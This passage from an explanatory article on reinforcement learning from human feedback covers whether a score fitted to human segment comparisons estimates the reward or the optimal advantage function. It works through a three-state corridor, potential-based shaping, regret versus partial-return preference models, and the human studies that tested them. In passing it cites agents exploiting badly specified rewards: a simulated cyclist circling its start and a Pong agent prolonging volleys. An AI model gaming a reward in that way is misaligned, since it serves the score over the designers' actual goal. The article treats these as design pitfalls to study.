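# When learning from preferences recovers the optimal advantage function instead of the reward

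## Rewards, advantages and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an agent when nobody can write a formula for what it should do. People compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. A program fits a numerical score to those choices, and a learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise that score. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots, video games and language models such as ChatGPT.

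Most of this work treats the fitted score as a reward, the quantity the agent should accumulate over time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this interpretation can be wrong. If people judge a stretch of behaviour by how far it falls short of the best behaviour available, the same fitting procedure estimates the optimal advantage function instead. A task with three states and two actions is enough to illustrate the difference.

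### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent takes an action a in its current state s, arrives in a next state s′ and receives a reward r(s, a, s′), which is a single number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

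The example is a corridor of three states, 1, 2 and 3, with a wall to the left of 1 and a goal to the right of 3. The agent can move left or right, but moving left in state 1 leaves it in place. Every step gives a reward of -1. The task ends at the goal, and the agent receives no further reward after that.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight:

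return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and an agent that walks straight from state 1 to the goal has a return of -3. With γ = 0.9 the same walk has a return of -1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and since every step in the corridor has the same reward, all actions are equally good and the agent has no reason to head for the goal. The discount factor is therefore part of the task description, because changing it can change which behaviour is best even when every reward stays the same. From here on, the corridor uses γ = 1.

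### Values and advantages

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. It is an expectation because the transitions and the policy itself may be random. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Its value function is V*, so V*(s) is the best expected return that any agent can achieve from s. In the corridor, V* is minus the number of steps to the goal, which gives -3, -2 and -1 for states 1, 2 and 3, and 0 at the goal.

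The action value Q* is the expected return from taking a particular action now, good or bad, and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E( r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) )

Here E stands for the average over possible next states. The state value is the action value of the best action, V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a). Subtracting one from the other gives the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) - V*(s)

No action can beat the best one, so A* is never positive. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and its size is the expected return that the agent gives up by choosing that action. If an agent in state 2 moves left, it receives a reward of -1 and lands in state 1, three steps from the goal, so Q* is -4. The best expected return from state 2 is -2, so the advantage of moving left is -2, because the agent wastes one step and needs another to return. Pushing against the wall in state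 1 has an advantage of only -1, because the agent wastes a step but stays in the same state.

| State | V* | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -3 | right | 2 | -1 | -3 | 0 |
| 1 | -3 | left (wall) | 1 | -1 | -4 | -1 |
| 2 | -2 | right | 3 | -1 | -2 | 0 |
| 2 | -2 | left | 1 | -1 | -4 | -2 |
| 3 | -1 | right | goal | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| 3 | -1 | left | 2 | -1 | -3 | -2 |

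The reward column has the same number in every row, so an agent given only these rewards has to look ahead, by planning or by trial and error, to learn whether left or right is better. The advantage column already includes the result of looking ahead, so an agent that picks the action with the highest A* in each state behaves optimally without planning. However, A* is specific to one layout. If the goal were moved to the left end of the corridor and the wall to the right, the reward of -1 per step would still describe the task correctly, but the old advantages would send the agent the wrong way.

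### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

Different reward functions can have the same optimal policies. Doubling every reward, for instance, doubles every return and keeps the ranking of policies the same. Other changes can alter which policy is optimal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step to the goal has a reward of -1. If that reward is raised to +1, the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever.

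Designers often want to add rewards that guide a learner, because one that gets no useful feedback until it reaches the goal by chance learns slowly. This is called reward shaping, and a well-known problem with it is that the added rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right. A move right now earns +2 and a move left still earns -1. Walking directly from state 1 to the goal earns 6 in total. Going from state 2 to state 3 and back earns only +1, but the agent can repeat this without limit, so the best policy is now to move back and forth. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to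 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. In an undiscounted task, an agent that returns to a state gains as much potential as it loses, so loops earn it no net bonus.

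The proof that optimal policies survive is short. The optimal action values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E( r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) )

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) - Φ(s) = E( r + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q*(s′, a′) - Φ(s′) ) )

This is the same equation for a task with reward r + F and action values Q*(s, a) - Φ(s). Potential-based shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. It also lowers V*(s) by Φ(s), so the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) - V*(s), doesn't change.

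Without discounting, the argument holds only if the potential of the end state is zero, and the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end state. An agent that pushes against the corridor wall forever violates that assumption, but this does no harm because its return is minus infinity with or without the shaping.

We can check this in the corridor with a potential equal to minus half the distance to the goal, which is -1.5, -1 and -0.5 for states 1, 2 and 3, and 0 at the goal. A move right now has a reward of -0.5, a move left from 2 or 3 has -1.5, and a push against the wall still has -1. The new state values are -1.5, -1 and -0.5. Moving left from state 2 has an action value of -1.5 - 1.5 = -3, which is 2 below the state value of -1, so the advantage is -2, as in the table. The immediate reward is now higher for moving towards the goal than for the alternative, which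 a learner can pick up sooner. Ng and his co-authors tried potentials based on the full estimated distance and on half of it in a larger grid, and reported substantial reductions in learning time. Choosing Φ = V* makes the shaped reward equal to the optimal advantage.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that is not of the potential form, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may change which policy is optimal in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later extended this result and described the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

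### From comparisons to a policy

So far somebody has supplied the reward, but in some tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised learning from human comparisons for such tasks. Others had used human comparisons earlier. In 2012, for example, Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs in small tasks, with features that the designers had chosen by hand. The 2017 paper used deep neural networks instead of those features and short clips instead of whole runs.

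The procedure has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of segments. A segment σ is a short sequence of states and actions. In the 2017 experiments, people watched each segment as a clip of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the comparison was left out of the data. A pair of numbers (μ₁, μ₂) records each remaining answer: (1, 0) if the person preferred σ₁, (0, 1) if the person preferred σ₂, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

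A program then looks for a function g(s, a), the learned score, that explains the answers. To do so it needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. The usual model adds up the score along each segment, giving totals G₁ and G₂, and puts the difference through the logistic function:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(G₁) / ( exp(G₁) + exp(G₂) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(-(G₁ - G₂)) )

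If two clips have equal totals, each is preferred with probability one half, and as the difference grows, the probability of preferring the clip with the higher total approaches one. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 for paired comparisons. The Elo system in chess, which predicts who will win from the gap between two ratings, is closely related. Christiano's team did not discount rewards within a clip, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when in the clip something happens. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

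The program chooses g to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the whole collection of comparisons D:

loss(g) = -Σ ( μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) )

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the answers people gave. Suppose a candidate score in the corridor assigns 0.5 to every move right and -0.5 to a push against the wall. One segment goes from 1 to 2 to 3, for a total of 1. Another pushes against the wall once and then moves to 2, for a total of 0. The model predicts that a person prefers the direct segment with probability 0.73. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss (with natural logarithms) if the person picks the direct segment, and 1.31 if the person picks the other. The fitting program adjusts the score to reduce the total loss.

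In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm treats g as the reward and trains a policy to collect as much of it as possible. Any standard algorithm works, because g gives every step a number, as a reward function does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

In practice the stages overlap. The policy produces new behaviour, people compare clips of it, and the program refits the score while training continues. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys.

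With the overlap in place, the method worked well for its time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. To the team's surprise, training on the robotics tasks with 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward worked slightly better than training on the true reward itself. The team tentatively suggested that the fitted score was better shaped, since it gave positive values to behaviour that high reward typically follows. A score can evidently be useful for training without exactly matching the reward behind the comparisons.

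The loss trains g to give each step a number so that the totals predict people's choices, but this doesn't determine what kind of quantity g is. The usual interpretation is that g estimates the reward, because people are assumed to prefer the segment with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. The second stage of the procedure relies on this assumption, since it trains a policy to accumulate g. Whether g is a reward depends on what people were judging when they compared the segments.

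## What people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour

The usual assumption is that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it. If Σr(σ) stands for the partial return of segment σ, the partial return preference model is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( Σr(σ₁) - Σr(σ₂) )

This is the logistic formula that Christiano and colleagues fitted, with the true reward in place of the learned score. It does not depend on how good the situation was when the segment began or on what is likely to happen after it ends.

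Knox and colleagues (2022) gave an example in which this omission matters. Two clips show a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out in danger of crashing but escapes with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a negative reward, for the scrape, so the partial return model predicts that people prefer the first, though most would presumably choose the second. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best behaviour available.

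### Regret when every action has a certain result

Regret is easiest to define in a task without chance. Before a step, the best return the agent can still get is V*(s). After the step it has received r, and it can get at most V*(s′) from there on. The regret of the step is the difference:

V*(s) - ( r + V*(s′) )

The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. Each state in the middle of the segment is the end of one step and the start of the next, so its value enters the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and the two cancel. This leaves

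regret(σ) = V*(start) - ( Σr(σ) + V*(end) )

The first term is the best total the agent could have reached from where it began. The part in brackets is the best total it can still reach after what it did. Regret is zero for an optimal segment and positive for any other.

The regret preference model puts this quantity through the same logistic function:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( regret(σ₂) - regret(σ₁) )

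The order of the two segments changes because lower regret is better.

The corridor shows how much the two models can differ. In one segment the agent starts in state 3 and takes two steps left, and in the other it starts in state 1 and takes two steps right.

| | Two steps left from 3 | Two steps right from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| V* of the start state | -1 | -3 |
| Partial return | -2 | -2 |
| V* of the end state | -3 | -1 |
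| Regret | -1 - (-2 - 3) = 4 | -3 - (-2 - 1) = 0 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial return model predicts that people choose each segment half the time. The regrets differ by 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the walk towards the goal with probability logistic(4), or about 0.98. Knox and colleagues used a pair with the same numbers in their 2023 paper and suspected that their readers would prefer the optimal segment.

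The figure of 0.98 depends on the size of the rewards. If we halve every reward in the corridor, the best policy stays the same, but the regrets differ by only 2 and the probability falls to 0.88. Under either model, the predicted choices become less consistent and closer to chance as the rewards shrink. We therefore have to fit a scaling factor before comparing the models with real answers.

Many familiar tasks resemble the corridor. In chess, go and football, the reward is the same at every moment until the game ends. Two clips of equal length from the middle of a game therefore have the same partial return, however well the players perform, so the partial return model predicts that people have no preference between a blunder and a winning move.

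In other comparisons the models agree. If ΔV(σ) is the change in state value over a segment, V*(end) - V*(start), then in a task without chance

regret(σ₂) - regret(σ₁) = ( Σr(σ₁) - Σr(σ₂) ) + ( ΔV(σ₁) - ΔV(σ₂) )

The partial return model uses only the first bracket. The two models give the same probability whenever the second bracket is zero, which happens if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, where the value is always zero. For example, an agent in state 2 can walk straight to the goal, for a partial return of -2, or step left first and then walk to the goal, for a partial return of -4. The regrets are 0 and 2, so both models predict that people prefer the direct walk with probability 0.88. The choice of model therefore matters little when people compare whole runs from one starting point, but much more when they compare short clips from the middle of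 a task, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

### Good decisions and good luck

The formula above gives odd results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 0.001. Buying a ticket has an expected return of 0.1 - 1 = -0.9, and not buying has a return of 0, so the optimal choice is not to buy and V* is 0. But a person who buys a ticket and wins ends up 99 ahead, and the formula gives them a regret of 0 - 99 = -99, so a poor decision counts as far better than the optimal one only because it turned out well.

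Knox and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term for luck to each step. Luck is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what it was worth on average:

( r + V*(s′) ) - Q*(s, a)

When we add this to the regret of the step, r + V*(s′) cancels:

V*(s) - ( r + V*(s′) ) + ( r + V*(s′) ) - Q*(s, a) = V*(s) - Q*(s, a) = -A*(s, a)

The winning ticket had a regret of -99 before the correction and luck of 99 + 0.9 = 99.9, so its corrected regret is -99 + 99.9 = 0.9. The losing ticket had a regret of 1 and luck of -1 + 0.9 = -0.1, so its corrected regret is 1 - 0.1 = 0.9. The two are equal because both buyers made the same decision and gave up the same expected return.

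With the correction, the regret of a segment is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, and the regret preference model becomes

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( ΣA*(σ₁) - ΣA*(σ₂) )

This is the partial return formula with the optimal advantage in place of the reward. In a deterministic task, the luck term is always zero, so both versions of regret are equal.

The uncorrected formula may still describe some people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treated it, with the sign reversed, as a separate model, in which people judge a segment by its change in expected return:

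( Σr(σ) + V*(end) ) - V*(start)

On this model, people prefer a winning ticket to no ticket, and no ticket to a losing one. On the regret model, they prefer no ticket to either kind of ticket, with probability logistic(0.9) = 0.71, and have no preference between winning and losing tickets. Both judgements are reasonable, because the lottery winner is a natural choice for who had the better day, while the person who kept the money made the better decision. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either way, depending partly on their training and the design of the survey.

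The regret model also requires people to recognise optimal behaviour. This is more plausible for a delivery route than for a chess endgame, and less plausible the less a person knows about the task. Methods that imitate human demonstrations usually make a similar assumption, that the demonstrators act optimally apart from random errors. People may also have wrong expectations about what will follow a segment, which a later model, the bootstrapped return, takes into account.

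Both models make two further assumptions. First, they use the logistic function, which comes from the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Economists and psychologists often use this rule, in which people make more mistakes when the options are close. Second, both formulas leave out discounting. A factor γ could easily be added for each step, but Knox and his co-authors were sceptical of choosing a value below 1 by hand, because research in economics and psychology has established that people do not usually discount the future at a constant rate.

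### The delivery study

To test either model, researchers need to know the reward that people have in mind, because partial return and regret both depend on it. Knox and colleagues therefore taught people a reward before asking for their preferences.

In their task, a van makes a delivery on a ten-by-ten grid, moving deterministically one cell at a time. Each move subtracts 1 from the score on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts an extra 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the task. Hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and also ends it. The team wanted a task in which people could easily see bad behaviour but would struggle to work out the best route from most cells. This made the test harder for the regret model, since people were bound to misjudge some segments.

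The instructions gave all the rewards as amounts of money and told people to get the best financial outcome for the van. Between the instructions, people drove the van on small maps that each taught one or two ideas, and then twice on the full map. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three steps long. They could choose the left segment, the right segment, "same" or "can't tell", and the team discarded the "can't tell" answers.

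The team recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It discarded the data of 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 others who at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

For each model, the team fitted only a scaling factor for the reward, then measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The third column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the answer people chose, ignoring ties.

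| Model | Test loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted combination | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return, though neither predicted them very well. Knox's team also tried adding a probability of random answers to its models, as Christiano's team had done, but fitting that probability to the data did not change the losses.

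The team also tested whether people take account of where a segment starts and ends. They grouped pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, either 1 or 2, so partial return could not explain any variation in the answers within a group. In these groups, people were more likely to choose a segment with a higher change in state value, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. This is stronger evidence against the partial return model than the difference in loss, because a person who cared only about rewards inside the segment would not show this pattern.

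The weighted combination in the last row of the table has separate weights for the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. The partial return model corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and the regret model to weights of -1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were -0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half the weight that the regret model predicts to where it started. As a result, they tended to favour segments that took place in good positions, even if the van had done nothing within the segment to get there.

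If we apply the weights, before scaling, to the two walks in the corridor, people would choose the walk towards the goal with a probability of about 0.73. The partial return model gives 0.5, and the regret model with unscaled rewards gives 0.98. Real people are noisier than this regret model and do not use quite the same formula.

### How far the result reaches

Regret has a modestly lower loss than partial return, by 0.05. Compared with guessing, regret reduced the loss by 0.12 and partial return by 0.07. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because neither model can predict a tie, and an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts. The size of the difference also depends on which pairs people saw. The team deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, which was a sensible way to find out which model is better. Random pairs of clips could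 give a different gap, and probably a smaller one if the models agree on most of them.

The team also discarded the data of about two thirds of the participants, and those who remained were unusually well prepared. The rule about sheep does not obviously favour one model, since both predict that people avoid the collision. The comprehension test could favour the regret model, which depends on people's ability to judge what the best behaviour would have been, because people who understand a task well can judge this better. The subjects had also played the task to the end, with instructions to make as much money as possible, which may have encouraged them to look ahead. A contractor who compares clips of an unfamiliar simulated robot has had no such preparation.

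Nothing in the grid was random, so each segment's change in expected return was its regret with the sign reversed, and the models based on these two quantities made identical predictions. The study therefore could not test whether people prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome. It gives good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment, at least in a small task that they understand. The evidence that regret correctly describes what they consider is weaker, because the weighted combination fitted the same data better.

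### Steering people towards a model

If people can judge in more than one way, researchers might be able to influence which way they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in five experiments. In each, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two groups that they tried to steer towards a particular model. Everybody first learned the task's rewards, as in the earlier study, so the aim was to change how people turned those rewards into preferences without changing their view of the rewards.

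In the first experiment, the team showed extra numbers on the screen next to each segment. One group saw the partial return, labelled "score". Another saw the best possible score from the start, the best possible score after the moves in the segment, and the difference between them, which is the regret and was labelled "opportunity cost". The team did not tell people to use these numbers. This experiment was a proof of concept, because in real applications nobody knows the reward, so the numbers can't be displayed.

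The second experiment instead trained people to calculate either the partial return or the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the end state. They practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and then compared 50 new pairs without help. The two segments in a pair nearly always had the same length and always had the same starting state. The value of the starting state therefore cancels, and the segment with the higher possible final score also has the lower regret.

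In the third experiment, people received the same training but then gave preferences in a different task with different rewards, in which a spaceship has to reach the Earth. This is closer to practice, where researchers could train people on a small task with known rewards before moving them to the task of interest.

The fourth experiment varied only the question between groups. The team asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The fifth experiment also varied only the question between groups, but it added chance to the delivery grid with tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, whatever the result. The team tried to steer one group towards regret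 with the question about decision-making, and the other towards change in expected return with "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the model the team was steering them towards, assuming the model predicts choices without noise.

| Method | Target model | People (steered / control) | Agreement in the control group | Agreement in the steered group |
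|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Information on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
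| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Information on the screen had a large effect for both models, and so did training when people stayed in the same task. In the new task, training towards partial return still worked and produced the highest agreement in any of the experiments, while training towards regret had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed this to fatigue. On a scale from 1 to 7 (very difficult), people in the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, against 1.2 in the partial return group. There may also have been less room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time.

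Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift towards partial return of about ten percentage points. Asking about decision-making did not significantly move people towards regret, either with or without chance. In the task with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" had the unintended effect of significantly improving the fit of the regret model but not that of the change-in-expected-return model.

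The answers of groups trained towards one model generally fitted that model best and the other model less well. If these groups had simply learned the rewards better than the control groups, their answers should have fitted both models better. When the team asked people afterwards how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those who had learned regret in the second experiment averaged 6.3 out of 7, and those who had learned partial return averaged 4.2. People can learn to follow partial return, but they seem to find it less convincing than regret as a way to judge behaviour.

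Nobody tried to steer the control groups, and in all four experiments without chance, their answers agreed with regret more often than with partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the 2022 study's result with new people and, in one case, a new task, although that task was also a small grid with rewards that people had just learned. Part of the difference may come from ties, since short segments in these grids often have equal partial returns, and the partial return model then predicts no preference.

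The control groups' preferences also matched regret less often in the first experiment (56%) than in the next three (69% to 73%). The segments in a pair usually started in different places in the first experiment and always started in the same place in the others. This would fit the earlier finding that people don't allow enough for where a segment starts. However, the team also selected the pairs differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

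The results do not show whether people who answer "Which path do you prefer?" are judging the decision or the outcome, including luck. In the task with tunnels, the control group's answers agreed with change in expected return 67.8% of the time and with regret 65.9% of the time, a difference too small to be conclusive with ten people. The lottery-ticket assumption therefore remains the least tested part of the regret model.

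Most of these experiments are limited by their small groups. From the second experiment onwards, each group had nine or ten people who gave about 50 answers each. The statistical tests compared individual answers, and answers from the same person are likely to resemble each other, so the results are probably less statistically significant than reported. The team also had to discard and replace many participants. In the fourth experiment, it discarded the data of 33 out of 60 people.

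Steering usually also improved the agent's final behaviour. In most of the experiments, fitting a reward with the model a group had been steered towards produced a near-optimal policy more often from that group's answers than from the control group's. The clearest exception was the group trained towards partial return in the second experiment. Its answers matched the model well but often led to poor policies, at least in part because partial returns can leave the best policy undetermined unless people also compare segments of different lengths.

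This is a reason to choose the question based on how the answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggested that researchers could even collect two sets of answers, one based on partial return and one based on regret. The first shows that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and the second shows that buying the ticket was a mistake, so together they contain more information than either alone.

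Other influences on people's answers have little to do with either formula. In 2023, Kim and colleagues proposed a model in which people weight some moments of a segment more than others and the reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier. Treiman and colleagues found in 2024 and 2025 that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach the system a norm. A person who does this is judging which answer would teach the system better, which neither partial return nor regret describes.

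## What the standard fit recovers

Whether the learned score is a reward or an advantage depends on what people were judging. We can see why by working out which scores minimize the loss.

### One formula for both models

The partial return and regret models differ only in the number that they add up for each step. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues therefore wrote them as a single formula:

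P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( Σg(σ₁) - Σg(σ₂) )

g is the reward r if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage A* if they judge by regret. The standard procedure fits this same formula regardless of which one people used.

Suppose many people compare the same pair of segments, and a fraction p of them prefer σ₁. If the model gives that answer a probability of q, the average loss is

-p log q - (1 - p) log(1 - q)

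This is smallest when q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough score, the model's probabilities therefore match the actual frequencies, and the fitted totals satisfy

G₁ - G₂ = log( p / (1 - p) )

The two walks in the corridor from the previous section were two steps right from state 1 and two steps left from state 3. People who judge by partial return split evenly between them, so the fitted totals are equal, and so are the partial returns. Of the people who judge by regret, 98.2% choose the walk to the right, so the fitted totals differ by log(0.982 / 0.018) = 4, which is the difference in summed advantage. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so the same code learns the reward from people who judge by partial return and the optimal advantage from people who judge by regret, apart from offsets that the comparisons don't determine.

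More comparisons from the same task cannot show whether the fit has recovered the reward r or the optimal advantage function A*, because a person who judges by regret under r gives the same answers as a person who judges by partial return and whose reward is A*. A low loss is evidence that people's choices depend on a sum of per-step scores, but not that those scores are rewards.

Most work still assumes that preferences depend on partial return, according to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from segment preferences without a reward model. The paper notes that this assumption is useful because a reward model can directly estimate the total reward for each segment. The regret model is equally easy to fit if we only want the advantage, because the standard code already does it. Recovering the underlying reward is harder, because we have to work out the best possible behaviour for each candidate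 reward.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example in which people choose by partial return, but a learner that models them as choosing by summed advantage infers a reward that conflicts with what they want. The corridor is a simpler example. Every step has the same reward, so people who judge by partial return are indifferent between any two segments of equal length. A learner that models these preferences as based on advantages infers that all actions are optimal, including pushing against the wall.

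### Offsets that the comparisons leave free

Adding an amount h to the score of each step leaves the predictions unchanged if h adds the same total to both segments in every pair. How freely we can choose h depends on which pairs people compare.

If all segments have the same length n, we can add the same constant c to every step without changing the difference between two segments' totals, because both totals rise by nc. In the corridor, when people compare all pairs of n-step segments, this is the only change that preserves every difference. If we slide a segment forward by one step, the old and new segments share every step except the first step of the old one and the last step of the new one. If h has the same total for both segments, it must be equal for those two steps, which are n steps apart. An agent in the corridor can push against the wall as often as it likes before any other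 step, so we can always find a push some multiple of n steps earlier. Every step must therefore have the same h as a push.

The table shows what the procedure learns from unlimited data in the corridor.

| Step | Score if people judge by partial return | Score if people judge by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Right from 1, 2 or 3 | c | c |
| Push against the wall in 1 | c | c - 1 |
| Left from 2 or 3 | c | c - 2 |

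The answers are the same for any value of c, including c = -1 for the true reward and c = 0 for the true advantage.

Some tasks leave more freedom. On a chessboard where every move is between a white square and a black one, we can add 1 to every step from a white square and subtract 1 from every step from a black one. Every two-step total stays the same, so comparisons of two-step segments cannot detect the change. Walls that the agent can push against remove this freedom, because the agent stays on the same square when it pushes.

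The data constrain g much less if both segments in every pair start in the same state and last one step. People then compare only actions within a state, so the data determine only differences such as g(s, a) - g(s, b). We can add a separate offset to the scores in each state, because it cancels in the difference. Adding V*(s) turns A*(s, a) into Q*(s, a), so the optimal advantage and the action value predict the same answers.

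The reward also becomes impossible to tell apart from them if the researcher doesn't already know it. A task's reward and its advantage can still predict different answers. In state 2 of the corridor, people who judge by partial return choose left and right equally often, while people who judge by regret choose right with probability logistic(2), or 0.88. But a researcher who sees 88% of people choose right, and doesn't know the reward, can explain it by either a reward or an advantage that is 2 higher for moving right. No other comparison in the data could contradict either explanation. Comparisons between two chatbot answers to the same prompt are data of this kind.

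Longer segments can restore the links between states. If people in the corridor compare two-step segments from the same start, one segment may continue from state 1 and the other from state 3, so the offsets of those states cancel only if they are equal. Together with the other pairs, this leaves only one constant free.

However, if the segments are whole runs from the same start to the end of the task, the links disappear again. If nothing is random, the two models then agree, so even a researcher who knew the reward could not tell from the comparisons which model people had followed.

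Adding a constant or a state offset to the scores never changes which action scores highest in a state, so it doesn't affect greedy use. It can change the best policy under reward use, as a later section explains.

### Why regret determines the best policy

Since some freedom always remains, a more useful test is whether unlimited data at least determine the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues formalised this test in a 2022 paper. They imagined a dataset containing every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely many times, with answers generated by a preference model from a true reward and discount factor. They then fitted a reward and discount factor to the data using the same preference model. They called the model identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every best-fitting reward and discount factor give the same set of optimal policies as the true ones.

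The regret model passes this test. The proof needs only two properties of the model, that people prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time, and that they choose each segment half the time when the regrets are equal. It has four steps:

1. The best-fitting reward reproduces the true probability for every pair of segments.
2. It therefore ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward.
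3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore the optimal ones, under both rewards.
4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it appears there in some optimal segment. Both rewards therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and hence the same optimal policies.

The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it works whether people make errors or always choose the segment with less regret.

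In this theorem, the learner fits a reward and calculates regret from it. The standard fit doesn't do this, but part of the argument still applies. If people judge by regret and compare steps from all states, the standard fit returns A* plus a constant, so the highest-scoring steps are optimal. An agent that acts greedily on the score therefore behaves optimally, even if the programmer believes the score is a reward.

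The theorem holds only if people follow the regret model, which the delivery study supports only partly, and compare every pair of segments. Even then, it guarantees only the optimal policies for the task in which people made their comparisons. Fitting the preferences does not recover the reward itself, because potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing any advantage.

### Where partial return leaves the best policy open

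Knox and colleagues also showed that the partial return model can fail the same test for three separate reasons, even when people follow it perfectly.

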